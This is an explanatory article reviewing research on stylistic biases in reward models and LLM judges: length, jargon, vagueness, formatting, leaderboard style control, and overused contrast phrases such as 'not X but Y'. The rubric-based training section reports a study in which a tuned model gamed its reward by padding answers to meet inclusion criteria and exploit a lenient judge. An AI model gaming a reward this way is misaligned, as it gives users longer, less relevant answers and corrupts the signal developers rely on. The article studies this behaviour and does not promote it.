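Developers have known about length bias for years, and some may now have overcorrected. *One Bias After Another (2026)* compared reward model scores for correct answers to maths questions with scores for wordier versions of the same answers. An older reward model scored the wordier versions higher, while some of the best current ones scored them lower. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much? (2026)* measured excess length in chatbot replies to prompts that need only a brief answer, and found no consistent trend across newer or more capable models. Many chatbots still add context, qualifiers or restatements to simple factual answers.

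The bias also appears in newer kinds of reward. A process reward model scores each step of a solution separately, which should help with the credit assignment problem. In *CoLD*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) lengthened steps in maths solutions by duplicating text or having a model reword it, without changing the mathematics. Each original and its longer version are close to a minimal pair, two texts that differ in one feature. The longer versions consistently scored higher. Rewording might occasionally make a step clearer, but duplicating text only pads it.

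This affects which solutions a developer gets. When one such model picked the best of 16 solutions on the MATH500 benchmark, 44.8% of its picks were correct. After Zheng and colleagues corrected it for length, its picks were 44% shorter and 49.2% were correct. Brevity alone is a poor guide, though, because one of the uncorrected models they tested chose shorter solutions than another and got fewer right.

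Rubric-based training is a newer way to reward open-ended answers. Each prompt comes with a checklist of weighted criteria, an LLM judge marks each criterion as met or unmet, and the reward is the share of the total weight that the response earns. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, this way on medical and science questions. In the medical run with the more accurate of two training judges, the average response grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

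The checklists may explain why answers get longer. The team classified 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded including something, such as a particular fact or advice to see a doctor. Only 8.6% depended on avoiding errors or unwanted content. The policy does not have the checklist while it writes, so an extra sentence might meet another criterion and risks little. Suppose a checklist has ten criteria of equal weight, and one more sentence has a 10% chance of meeting an unmet criterion. That sentence raises the expected reward by 0.01 even if the reader has no use for it. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse (2026)* adds that when developers sum the criteria, a response can miss a critical one and make up the lost reward by meeting easier ones.

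Mistakes by the training judge make this gamble more likely to succeed. Mahmoud and colleagues examined cases where the judge gave credit but three stronger models unanimously rejected it. In about 21% of these cases, the judge had accepted text on the right general topic when the criterion required a specific claim. A sentence like the one about preserving many foods could earn a reward that way.

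The three stronger models also compared the trained model's medical answers with the original model's. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they judged by the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they judged without it. On scales from 1 to 7, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but relevance fell by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

Some of this reversal probably comes from the instructions. The prompt for judging without the rubric listed conciseness among the qualities to rate and included an instruction to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. The trained model's answers did contain more errors, so padding wasn't their only fault. For the same medical prompt, responses that met more of the presence criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53), while meeting the other criteria had no relation to length. Mahmoud and colleagues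 call this evidence correlational and did not retrain the model with rebalanced criteria to test for a causal effect.

### When people want a longer answer

Longer answers are sometimes better, as one of Singhal and colleagues' samples shows. A multiple-choice question asks which mixture a strong magnet will separate. Before tuning, the model picked paper cups and plastic cups. After tuning, it correctly picked iron nails and aluminium nails, then discussed every other option at length.

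*Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (Bu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) argues that the right length depends on the question. People who ask for an explanation for a five-year-old typically want detail, while someone who asks what makes garlic spicy wants a direct reply. In a separate dataset, the correlation between human ratings and length also varied between topics such as baking and legal advice. Suppressing length for every question would therefore discard part of what people were judging.

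To test this, Bu and colleagues separated the WebGPT comparisons they considered length-sensitive from the rest. An ordinary reward model chose wrongly on 19% of the length-sensitive pairs. Two existing corrections for length raised that error rate to about 45%, and overall accuracy fell from 62% to 59% with one and 58% with the other. But the rise in errors is partly automatic, because they divided the pairs by the lengths of the chosen and rejected responses, and a model that stops favouring long responses is bound to misjudge some pairs in which people chose the longer one. The fall in overall accuracy shows that length helped to predict people's choices, but it doesn't show whether people wanted the extra content or were merely impressed by the extra words.

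Their own reward model estimates from the prompt how much length should count. It reached 63% accuracy, and the policy trained with it averaged 228 tokens, compared with 261 for the policy trained with the ordinary reward model. GPT-4o preferred the shorter policy's answers 37% to 28%, and the rest were ties. A judge's bias toward longer answers can't explain that result, but it might explain why another policy, trained on length-balanced data and averaging only 125 tokens, lost to the ordinary one 45% to 25%.

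## Lists, jargon and vague wording

Vagueness is harder to isolate than length because a vague answer usually differs from a specific one in other ways too. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by using a language model to rewrite answers, strengthening one feature while keeping the rest roughly the same. Besides length, it tests structure (mainly lists), jargon, vagueness and sycophancy, which is excessive agreement with the user.

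To make a pair for jargon, GPT-4o answered a question as helpfully as it could, rewrote the answer to add jargon, and then rewrote that version to remove the jargon. The team compared only the two rewrites, following *RATE* (2024). Rewriting has side effects, such as a change of tone, and a comparison with the original would mix these with the effect of jargon. Because both texts in the pair are rewrites, most side effects should cancel.

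There were 100 pairs for each feature. Four reward models, all trained on the same 80,000 preference pairs, scored them. Three people also judged each pair, and the majority decided. The paper reports two measures:

- The skew rate is the share of pairs in which a judge favours the version with more of the feature.
- The miscalibration rate is the share of pairs in which a model's choice differs from the human majority.

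If people and a reward model each choose the jargon version in 20 of 100 pairs, their skew rates are equal. But if none of the model's 20 pairs are among the people's 20, they disagree on 40 pairs.

Across the five features, the reward models disagreed with people 39.4% of the time. Disagreement was lowest for structure, at about 13%, because the reward models preferred the structured versions 89.5% of the time and people preferred them about as often. The appendix gives the same prompt for removing structure as for removing sycophancy. This is probably a copying error, but if the team used that prompt, the structure result means little. Disagreement was about 41% for sycophancy, where people chose the agreeable version more often than the reward models did. It was highest for jargon and vagueness, at more than 50% for each.

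### Jargon and vagueness

People chose the jargon version in only 20.9% of pairs, compared with 47.5% for the reward models. The reward models were thus nearly indifferent to jargon, which people clearly disliked. A judge that picked the jargon version at random 47.5% of the time would disagree with people on about 49% of pairs. The reward models disagreed with people slightly more often than that, so their scores on these pairs did not predict when people would accept technical language.

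Indifference is enough to cause trouble, because tuning with reward models like these would leave in place any unwanted jargon from SFT.

Jargon can be precise. One of the paper's examples rewrites a plain sentence about exercise and blood pressure to say that physical activity "facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis". The phrase means that activity keeps blood flow stable, and a physiologist might be happy with it. For someone who asked a plain question, though, it adds nothing to "helps maintain healthy blood pressure". People disagree about when jargon is useful. The paper's agreement figures imply that the three judges were unanimous on only about a third of the jargon pairs, so some of their disagreement with the reward models is noise in the human votes.

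Vagueness is closer to the loose constructions in the bread example. The paper illustrates it with two answers to a question about the health benefits of regular exercise:

- Specific: "Regular exercise reduces visceral fat, lowering inflammation and diabetes risk."
- Vague: "Exercise helps with weight, improves body composition, supports health, and enhances well-being."

The vague answer is true and on topic, but "supports health" only repeats the premise of a question about health benefits, and "improves body composition" adds little to "helps with weight". Its four claims could go in any order because none of them explains another. In the specific answer, the loss of visceral fat (fat around the organs) explains the lower inflammation and diabetes risk. That answer also has a trailing "-ing" clause, which states a real consequence.

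The reward models scored the vague version higher about 61% of the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that vague statements are harder to prove wrong, so labelers penalize them less.

The reward models' apparent preference for vague answers could partly be a preference for lists, since they also strongly favoured structure. In one tested pair, about how researchers have studied the generation of clarification questions, the specific answer is written in paragraphs and names types of model, while the vague answer is a bulleted list with headings such as "Ongoing Challenges" and "Prospective Trajectories".

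The human evidence on vagueness is also weaker than the human evidence on the other features. The questions were about research on language processing and needed expert judges, so three of the paper's authors served as the judges, and they presumably knew what the study was testing.

### How much the training data explain

To find where the biases came from, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of the preference pairs used to train the reward models. People had chosen the structured response in 65.5% of the pairs where only one response was structured, and the response with jargon in 54.4% of the pairs where only one used jargon.

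This seems enough to explain the result for jargon. The reward models' 47.5% is much closer to the 54.4% in their training data than to the 20.9% among people who judged jargon in isolation. The paper plausibly suggests that the two human figures differ because features occur together in ordinary data, so an answer full of technical terms may also be the more knowledgeable one. When a rewrite changes only the wording, people notice the jargon and dislike it.

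The labels explain less about vagueness and length. People's choices were related to both features in about the same way in the training sample as in the test pairs, where people tended to prefer shorter responses and less vague ones. Yet a strong reward model's choices had a correlation of 0.67 with length, compared with −0.09 for people's choices.

*Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, a theoretical paper, describes two ways preference tuning can pick up an irrelevant feature. The feature may be more common in preferred responses on average, or it may be correlated with something that matters. The second could apply to vagueness. An answer that mentions eight aspects of a topic is often more complete than one that mentions two, so a reward model that learned to reward coverage might give an answer credit for mentioning eight aspects even if it says nothing about any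 of them.

### How little data a formatting bias needs

Formatting is easier to isolate in an experiment, because a program can remove bold type or list markers without changing the words. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) first measured formatting in existing judgments. On Chatbot Arena, 7.6% of the answers people preferred contained bold text, compared with 4.5% of those they rejected. For GPT-4's judgments on AlpacaEval, the figures were 42.8% and 16.8%. These gaps could arise because better models use more bold, so the team also removed one kind of formatting at a time from responses and had models compare the two versions. Across 200 pairs for each kind, GPT-4 Turbo favoured the version with bold 89.5% of the time and the version with emojis 87%.

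The open reward models had less consistent preferences. One scored the version with bold higher in 98% of pairs but had no preference about lists, and another scored the version with emojis higher in only 15% of pairs.

Bold type could reverse GPT-4's judgment. Two answers to a question about the length of a building's shadow both gave the correct 148.51 metres, and GPT-4 preferred the one with more formal notation. After the researchers put parts of the other answer in bold, GPT-4 preferred that one.

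The team then created such a bias on purpose. They removed every response with the relevant formatting from a preference dataset, added a few pairs in which the formatted version was preferred, and trained reward models on the modified dataset.

| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Bold version scored higher | List version scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
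| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

About 100 pairs, or 0.14% of the original dataset's 71,600, were enough to turn a reward model with no preference for lists into one that favoured them in 71.5% of pairs.

The experiment probably overstates how easily this happens by accident. The two responses in each added pair differed only in formatting, so the reward model could learn nothing else from them. The filtered data also contained no formatted responses that lost, whereas ordinary preference data include plenty of bad answers with lists.

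Zhang and colleagues also used these reward models to tune policies. A Llama 3 model that already used a lot of bold text and lists used more of both after DPO, even when the reward model had been trained on no examples of either. Online training, in which the reward model scores new responses from the policy as it learns, increased the formatting further. One round with 20,000 prompts produced about as much formatting as ordinary DPO with 60,000. Each increase in formatting during online training gives the reward model more of it to reward, whereas a fixed set of pairs contains only the formatting that the starting model used.

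The steps of a recipe are easier to follow as a list, but a list also lets a writer put claims next to each other without stating how they are related. Explanations often depend on words like "because" and "unless", and some of these words tend to disappear when a model turns an explanation into bullet points.

### Style control on Chatbot Arena

If voters like formatting, a leaderboard based on their votes will reward it. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes how Chatbot Arena, which the research group LMSYS ran, tried to separate style from substance. The method resembles the AlpacaEval length correction, but it uses human votes and counts formatting as well as tokens. In slightly simplified notation, the probability that model A's answer beats model B's is

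$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\Big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_k \gamma_k z_k\Big), \qquad z_k \propto \frac{f_k(A) - f_k(B)}{f_k(A) + f_k(B)}$$

The strengths of the two models are $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$, which are unrelated to the KL penalty. The count $f_k$ is the number of tokens, headers, bold elements or lists in an answer, and $\gamma_k$ is how much voters respond to a difference in that count. Dividing by the sum makes the difference relative, so a 20-token gap gives a ratio of 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens but only 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520. A regression on all the votes estimates every $\beta$ and $\gamma$ together, and the style-controlled leaderboard ranks models by $\beta$ alone.

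Length had the largest coefficient, 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold. If the features are measured in standard deviations, as is usual, an answer that is one standard deviation longer wins 56% of votes between equally strong models, and an answer with one standard deviation more list formatting wins 51%. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111. Much of the apparent preference for lists is therefore a preference for long answers, which also tend to contain lists.

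The ranking still changed considerably. GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 6th to 4th and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th.

The analysis uses only existing votes. Like the AlpacaEval correction, it can remove credit for useful length, as in LMSYS's example of a worked explanation. It also can't adjust for habits that nobody has written code to measure. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* describes how the site later added controls for emojis and emotional tone, but the analysis still doesn't adjust for vague sentences in plain prose.

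### Reward models and the style of other models

A model's style also includes its favourite words and sentence patterns, which nobody can list in full. *One Bias After Another* measures style without a list, by asking how probable a response is under different language models. Let $s_m(y \mid x)$ be the log probability that model $m$ gives to response $y$, divided by the response's length in bytes. The style measure is

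$$\Delta s_m(x,y) = s_m(y \mid x) - \operatorname*{median}_{p \neq m}\, s_p(y \mid x)$$

where $p$ runs over the other models in a panel of ten. Subtracting the median removes the predictability that all the models agree on, so a positive value means that the response is more typical of $m$ than of the others. The paper then correlates this measure with the scores that five reward models gave to 4,800 responses.

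The average correlation, ignoring sign, was between 0.08 and 0.12 for each reward model, which corresponds to about 1% of the variation in how it ranked responses. But all five reward models tended to rank text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct higher, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37, the highest of which corresponds to about 14% of the variation. Their rankings differed more for text typical of other models. One tended to rank text typical of Gemma-2-9B lower (−0.23) and text typical of Llama-2-7B higher (0.16), while another tended to rank the Llama-2-7B style lower (−0.21).

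The paper concludes that model style contaminates the rewards. That may be right, but the correlations don't separate style from quality, since text to which a capable model assigns unusually high probability may simply be better. A shared Qwen family style is an unlikely explanation, because every correlation was slightly or clearly negative for Qwen2.5-0.5B, a much smaller model from the same series. Capability can't be the whole explanation either, because the newer Qwen3-8B had correlations of only 0.06 to 0.15.

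### A benchmark where style mattered little

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reward models can pick the answer that suits a particular user. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that met the user's known requirements and another that deliberately avoided them. The reward models normally received only the question and the answers, and even the best model was right only about 76% of the time.

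The team then checked whether surface cues could explain the scores. One simple classifier used only function words (such as "the" and "of"), and another used only features such as sentence length and punctuation. Neither got above 65%. When another model paraphrased every answer, the accuracy of six reward models changed by at most 2.1 percentage points. Ma and colleagues conclude that the reward models were responding to meaning and not to "superficial template cues".

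The checks are less conclusive than they seem. The same six reward models averaged between 60% and 68% on the original answers, so a classifier that used only style did about as well as some of them. This shows that the answers differed in style, but not that the classifiers and reward models used the same cues, because only the classifiers had trained on pairs from this benchmark. The paraphrasing changed words and syntax but preserved meaning, so a vague answer would have stayed vague.

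Even if the conclusion is right, it is compatible with the biases in the other studies. Suppose that a reward model's score is the sum of a content score $q$ and a bonus $b$ for each unit of some surface feature $f$. Its preference between two answers then depends on

$$r(y_1) - r(y_2) = \big[q(y_1) - q(y_2)\big] + b\,\big[f(y_1) - f(y_2)\big]$$

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to make the first bracket zero, so that even a small $b$ would decide the comparison. In Ma and colleagues' benchmark, one model wrote both answers in much the same style, which makes the second bracket small, but the answers differed greatly in content. Human raters gave the preferred answers about 4.9 out of 5 for meeting the user's requirements and the rejected ones about 1.5. A reward model that gives lists a large bonus could still do well on this benchmark, because usually both answers or neither would get the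 bonus.

Preference tuning produces both kinds of comparison. Responses to a prompt often come from a single policy, as in Ma and colleagues' benchmark, but only some contain a list. In Zhang and colleagues' DPO experiment, every pair consisted of the best and worst of five responses from the same model, yet bold text and lists still became more common.

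## "Not X but Y" in Chinese answers

A program can find every "not X but Y" in a text, but deciding whether the contrast belongs there takes a reader who knows the context. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, describe a user of the Chinese social network Weibo who complained about contrasts that insert an unnecessary negation before linking loosely related claims. Another user observed that people write this way too, and recommended judging whole passages. They may both be right, because the same grammar can express a real distinction or add empty emphasis.

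*Not X, but When* (Peng, Jing and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to tell the two apart. It studies the Mandarin construction *bushi X, ershi Y*, a close equivalent of "not X, but Y".

### A decision tree for contrasts

Suppose an answer about a slow server includes the sentence "The bottleneck is not the CPU but the disk." An annotator who uses Peng and colleagues' decision tree works through a series of checks and stops at the first one the sentence fails:

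1. Is the contrast free of defects? It is defective if it conflicts with the facts, wrongly attributes a view to someone, or misfires in some other way. If the server's logs show the CPU running flat out and the disk idle, the sentence is simply wrong.
2. Do X and Y belong in one contrast? A CPU and a disk do, because either could be the bottleneck.
3. Does the context make X a live alternative? It does if the person asked whether to buy a faster CPU, but not if they only asked how to replace a failing disk.
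4. Does rejecting X tell the reader something new? It does if the CPU is still a suspect. If an earlier paragraph showed that the CPU is nearly idle, the reader has already ruled it out.

A use that fails the first check is defective. One that passes it but fails any of the others is optional, meaning correct but unneeded. One that passes them all is substantive.

For the third check, annotators have to find the evidence in the context outside the contrast itself. Writing "not the CPU" is enough to make a reader imagine someone who blamed the CPU, so nearly every contrast would pass if it counted as its own evidence.

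The paper illustrates this check with two answers about sport. In one, a victory speech by a swimmer long troubled by injury, what flashes through the swimmer's mind is "not the moment I touched the wall" but every morning of the past few years. This contrast is substantive because a new champion would naturally think of the finish, and the injury gives a reason to set it aside. The other answer, a commentary on Lionel Messi's World Cup title, attributes the title to the twenty-odd years he gave for "this most complete redemption", not to his finally winning. Nobody had suggested that the title was merely a matter of winning, so this contrast is optional.

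The Messi sentence arguably should have failed the first check, since a team gets the title by winning the final. The annotators were instructed to use the reading that the context supports, which usually means treating a denial like this as rhetoric, so a stricter annotator would find more defects.

### How often people and models use it

Peng and colleagues sent 1,061 prompts from four benchmarks to five commercial models. They compared the answers with 572,412 characters of existing human writing, including medical answers, exam explanations, school essays and role-played travel enquiries. The comparison covers four kinds of task, weighted equally: professional questions, general questions, Chinese comprehension and writing.

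| | Uses per 10,000 Chinese characters | Relative to people | Answers with at least one use |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.94 | 1 | |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 2.38 | 2.5 | 11.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.41 | 3.6 | 17.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.59 | 4.9 | 31.6% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 6.75 | 7.2 | 34.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 8.68 | 9.2 | 23.5% |

The last column averages over the benchmarks, not the four kinds of task. DeepSeek's model used the construction about once every 1,150 characters, and people used it about once every 10,600.

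The human rate is based on only 38 uses. If those uses were independent of each other, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.7 to 1.3 per 10,000 characters. The lowest model rate is still 1.8 times the top of that range, so sampling error can't account for the gap.

A more serious problem is that the people and the models were not answering the same prompts. People used the construction 1.3 times per 10,000 characters on general questions, 0.2 times on professional ones, and never in 100,000 characters of role play. If the models' prompts invited more correction or flourish than the people's tasks did, some of the gap would come from the prompts. However, every model's average was higher than the human rate for any kind of task. The search was also slightly broader for the human texts, where it accepted contrasts without a comma or split across sentences, which may understate the gap.

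A smaller Chinese comparison had a similar result for a related phrase. Qian (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"*, compared 24 outputs from small models with 86 essays from China's college entrance examination. The frame "not only X but even more Y" appeared 3.24 times per 1,000 words in the model outputs and 0.12 times in the essays. It appeared in every model output but only 10% of the essays.

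### Mostly unneeded, seldom wrong

A high rate would be harmless if all the contrasts were useful. Peng and colleagues applied the tree to 307 uses from the models' answers.

| Outcome | Reason | Uses | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective | Conflicts with the facts | 2 | 0.7% |
| Defective | Misattributes something | 2 | 0.7% |
| Optional | X and Y do not belong in one contrast | 2 | 0.7% |
| Optional | X is not a live alternative | 74 | 24.1% |
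| Optional | Rejecting X adds nothing new | 86 | 28.0% |
| Substantive | Passes every check | 141 | 45.9% |

Of the models' 307 uses, 162 (52.8%) were optional, meaning the contrast was unnecessary, and only four (1.30%) were defective, meaning the contrast was wrong. A fact-checker would therefore be of little use in training the habit away, because it would flag the four defective uses and pass the 162 optional ones.

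Of the two common kinds of optional contrast, the substantive kind typically came about a third of the way through an answer, and the kind without a live alternative came just past the middle. Contrasts that added nothing new typically came 86% of the way through. About a third of these followed a summarizing phrase, compared with 8% of the substantive ones. Many are probably closing lines that restate a distinction the answer has already drawn.

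The human uses looked better than the models'. Of the 38, the team excluded five that were quotations or remarks about language. Among the other 33, four rejected something that was not a live alternative, seven added nothing new, one was defective, and 21 (64%) were substantive, compared with 46% for the models. With so few human uses, this difference is on the edge of what chance could produce. A third of the human contrasts were optional, so an optional contrast is poor evidence that a model wrote a text.

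Combining the labels with the frequencies gives estimated rates of optional and substantive contrasts. People produced about 0.3 optional contrasts per 10,000 characters. If the 52.8% applied to every model, the models produced between 1.3 and 4.6, or from 4 to 15 times as many. But they would also have produced between 1.1 and 4.0 substantive contrasts, compared with about 0.6 for people. So even without the optional contrasts, the models would use the construction more often than people do. Perhaps the prompts gave the models more misconceptions to correct, or perhaps too many contrasts were labeled substantive. These estimates are rough because Peng and colleagues did not draw the 307 uses to estimate exact proportions and don't report proportions for each model.

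The labels are the weakest part of the study. Claude Sonnet 5.5 labelled the model uses, and people reviewed its labels. Codex, an OpenAI coding agent, labelled the human uses, but nobody reviewed those labels. When two people with training in linguistics independently labelled the same 100 cases, they agreed on the outcome (substantive, optional or defective) in 77 and on the exact label in 66. Some of that agreement is due to chance. The finding that few uses are defective is probably reliable, but different annotators could easily divide the substantive and optional uses differently.

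### Do evaluators notice whether the contrast is needed?

To see what a training signal would reward, Peng and colleagues edited the answers and compared how evaluators scored the versions. One edit changed the contrast to "Y, not X", and another kept only Y. The rest of each answer stayed the same, so each original and its edited version are close to a minimal pair.

Edits can make a sentence clumsy, and an evaluator might prefer the original for that reason alone. The team therefore also scored the versions on up to 24 general aspects of quality and kept only pairs with identical scores on all of them. This left 57 to 71 pairs for each comparison. The table shows how often five open reward models scored each version higher, excluding ties.

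| Reward model | Original against reversed order | Original against Y alone |
|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 36 to 10 (78%) | 39 to 18 (68%) |
| Skywork | 30 to 11 (73%) | 36 to 16 (69%) |
| OffsetBias | 38 to 14 (73%) | 29 to 26 (53%) |
| ArmoRM | 24 to 20 (55%) | 38 to 17 (69%) |
| InternLM2 | 16 to 28 (36%) | 28 to 24 (54%) |

Three of the five reward models clearly preferred the original order. Both versions make the same claims at about the same length, so these models seem to reward the rhetorical build-up of rejecting X first. ArmoRM had no clear preference, and InternLM2 leaned the other way, but its 16 to 28 split could be chance.

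The comparison with Y alone is harder to interpret. Cutting "not X" also shortens the answer and removes some content, so length bias could explain part of the preference. ArmoRM scored the original higher only when the alternative was shorter.

The reward models barely distinguished substantive contrasts from optional ones. On average across the five models, removing a substantive contrast lowered the score by only 0.015 standard deviations more than removing an optional one, and the 95% interval almost reached zero. Reversing the order showed no detectable difference between the two kinds.

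The team also tested two LLM judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, with standard criteria such as relevance and concision. It gave each judge every pair in both orders. A score of 1 meant a strong preference for the original, 0.75 a weak preference, 0.5 a tie, and anything lower a preference for the edited version.

Claude slightly preferred the original to Y alone, whether or not the contrast informed the reader. Its average score for the original was 0.632 when the contrast was substantive, 0.630 when X was not a live alternative and 0.638 when rejecting X added nothing new. A judge would average about 0.63 by weakly preferring the original in one presentation order and calling a tie in the other. For the reversed order, Claude's averages were all between 0.563 and 0.567.

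GPT-6.1 Sol was closer to neutral, with an average of 0.519 for keeping contrasts that had no live alternative. For both judges and both edits, the average for substantive contrasts was within 0.006 of the average for optional ones, and none of the differences was statistically distinguishable from zero. The GPT result is weaker evidence of insensitivity, because GPT called nearly everything a tie and so had little preference to vary. Claude noticed the edits and preferred the originals, so inattention can't explain its result.

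Claude Sonnet 5.5 also produced the labels that define the groups. Mislabelled cases would blur a real difference between needed and unneeded contrasts, so the comparison could have missed a small sensitivity to that difference. When the model had the decision tree to apply, it marked 74 contrasts as having no live alternative, but when it had to choose the better answer under general criteria, it preferred to keep those same contrasts. Whether the judging prompt requires the distinction seems to matter more than whether the model can make it.

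Claude, the judge, preferred the original Messi commentary to the reversed version, explaining that the sentence was "slightly odd logically but reads smoothly and passionately". It identified the flaw but gave it little weight. The paper reports that the reward models FsfairX, Skywork and OffsetBias all scored the swimmer's original sentence above the version with Y alone, but only one of them did so for the Messi sentence. A context-sensitive evaluator would produce that pattern, but the averages over all the answers suggest that this pair was unusual.

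### What the preference data can and cannot show

If people or judges prefer answers that contain the construction, it should appear more often in chosen answers than in rejected ones. Peng and colleagues counted it in two public collections of preference pairs, which developers used to tune the open models Tülu 3 and OLMo 2.

| | Tülu 3 | OLMo 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 271,958 | 376,910 |
| Chosen answers with the construction | 86 | 253 |
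| Rejected answers with the construction | 75 | 200 |
| Relative difference | +14.7% | +26.5% |

The percentages make the differences seem larger than the counts do. The Tülu difference is 11 answers in more than 250,000 pairs, which is well within chance. The two collections also share most of their prompts, so they aren't independent confirmations.

The difference disappears when Peng and colleagues adjust for answer length and the share of Chinese text. Longer answers have more room for any phrase, and an answer in English can't contain a Mandarin one. After adjustment, an answer with the construction had 0.95 times the odds of being chosen as one without it in Tülu 3, and 1.04 times in OLMo 2. Both intervals comfortably include 1, which would mean no preference.

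This doesn't rule out the preference labels as a cause. By the earlier formula for the ideal policy, with $\beta$ at 0.1, making a rare phrase 9.2 times as frequent requires a bonus of only about 0.22, which corresponds to judges choosing the answer with the phrase about 55.5% of the time. The interval for OLMo 2 runs from 0.84 to 1.29, and its upper end corresponds to a bonus of 0.25. The data are compatible both with no preference and with one strong enough to produce the largest gap in the study. The models did not start from the human rate, so the calculation shows only that these counts are a weak test.

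English counts are just as hard to summarize. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) found that "not X but Y" lowered an answer's odds of being chosen in the Tülu 3 data, which GPT-4o judged (odds ratio 0.81), but raised them in HelpSteer3, which people judged (odds ratio 1.25).

Public data may offer little evidence about the five commercial models, whose developers trained them on preferences that outsiders cannot inspect. Peng and colleagues found that the construction became more frequent across the tuning stages of several open models, though mostly still below the human rate. They state that controlled retraining would be needed to establish which stage or data caused the increase. They did not test whether readers mind an unneeded contrast.

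### The same figure in English, by genre

People use the construction at very different rates in different kinds of writing, so a single ratio of model use to human use can hide large differences between genres. In *Artificial Epanorthosis*, Boggia (2026) compared the rates genre by genre in English. Epanorthosis is the classical name for correcting one's own words, often with stronger ones. Boggia counted three forms: "not X, but Y", "not only X but Y", and the two-sentence version, "Not X. Y."

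Three sizes of Anthropic's Claude wrote the model texts in response to neutral prompts that never mentioned rhetoric. The human texts ranged from Wikipedia articles to Mill's *On Liberty*. Boggia split all the texts into windows of a few hundred words and counted uses per 10,000 words.

| Genre | People | Models | Ratio | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia articles | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.00 |
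| Journalism | 2.4 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 0.89 |
| Academic abstracts | 3.6 | 7.8 | 2.2 | 0.28 |
| Fiction | 7.5 | 4.1 | 0.5 | 0.38 |
| Informal questions and answers | 8.2 | 1.3 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Argument | 17.2 | 22.0 | 1.3 | 0.37 |
| Oratory | 14.9 | 33.5 | 2.2 | 0.03 |

In oratory, the models used the "not X but Y" figure about twice as often as people did. The two larger models accounted for the excess, with rates of 37 and 46, while the smallest matched the human rate. In informal answers, the models used it about a fifth as often as people did on Stack Exchange. Boggia interprets this as a failure of appropriateness, in which models add the figure where it flatters an audience and omit it where a colleague would use it to qualify a claim.

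If the shortfall in informal answers is real, it is hard to reconcile with the simplest account of reward optimization, in which a uniform bonus for the construction would make it more common in every genre. A shortfall in one genre would require either a reward that varied with the kind of prompt or example answers from an earlier training stage that were plainer than human writing. Boggia attributes the overuse mainly to preference tuning, but this is an inference, since the study didn't compare models before and after tuning.

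The evidence is still too limited to support much theory. The model samples for the two notable genres contain 17 and 21 windows. Boggia ran seven tests without correcting for their number, and acknowledges that neither result would meet the threshold of a strict correction, a p-value below about 0.007. All three models come from one developer. The human speeches include Lincoln's and Jefferson's, so the difference in oratory could partly reflect changes in public speaking since the nineteenth century.

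The counting method could matter even more. Boggia didn't validate the English detector, but did check an Italian version against 206 hand-labelled windows. That version's flags were correct 82% of the time on model text but only 17% of the time on human text, because people often use the same words for ordinary contrasts that don't correct anything. If the English detector's flags were correct at the same rates, the true figures for informal answers would be about 1.4 for people and 1.1 for the models, nearly eliminating the models' shortfall. In oratory, the figures would be about 2.5 and 27, so the models' rate would be about eleven times the human rate instead of twice.

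## "Rather than" in research papers

A program can count "rather than" more reliably than "not X but Y". Zamaraeva and colleagues had a language model check 50 matches from research papers of 2019 and 50 from papers of 2026, and all 100 were real contrasts. The team works in natural language processing (NLP) and chose the phrase because it kept annoying them in papers they were reviewing.

One study compared 4,744 papers from 2019 in the archive of the Association for Computational Linguistics with 1,821 preprints from 2026 in the association's format. Use of "rather than" rose sevenfold, from 0.134 to 0.993 per 1,000 words, and the share of papers containing it rose from 36% to 94%. No paper from 2019 used it more than 12 times, while one from 2026 used it 69 times, about once every 170 words.

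Authors switching from "instead of" and "as opposed to" could explain only a small part of the rise in "rather than". Combined use of those two phrases fell by 0.078 per 1,000 words, which is 9% of the rise. The form "X, not Y" also became about ten times as common, after a correction for false matches. Authors in this field now reject alternatives much more often than they did in 2019.

AI-assisted writing is the obvious possible cause, but nobody knows how much of any given preprint a model wrote, so the team had models write papers from scratch. Each model received the title and abstract of a real paper, wrote a draft, and then revised it in response to a review by GPT-4o. The team asked for about eight pages, but GPT-4o's own drafts were less than a quarter of that length. None of the prompts contained "rather than". The table shows uses of the phrase per 1,000 words.

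| Writer | 2019 abstracts, draft | 2019 abstracts, revised | 2026 abstracts, draft | 2026 abstracts, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.62 | 1.98 | 1.80 | 2.20 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 1.98 | 1.84 | 2.24 | 1.89 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.89 | 1.08 | 1.19 | 1.36 |
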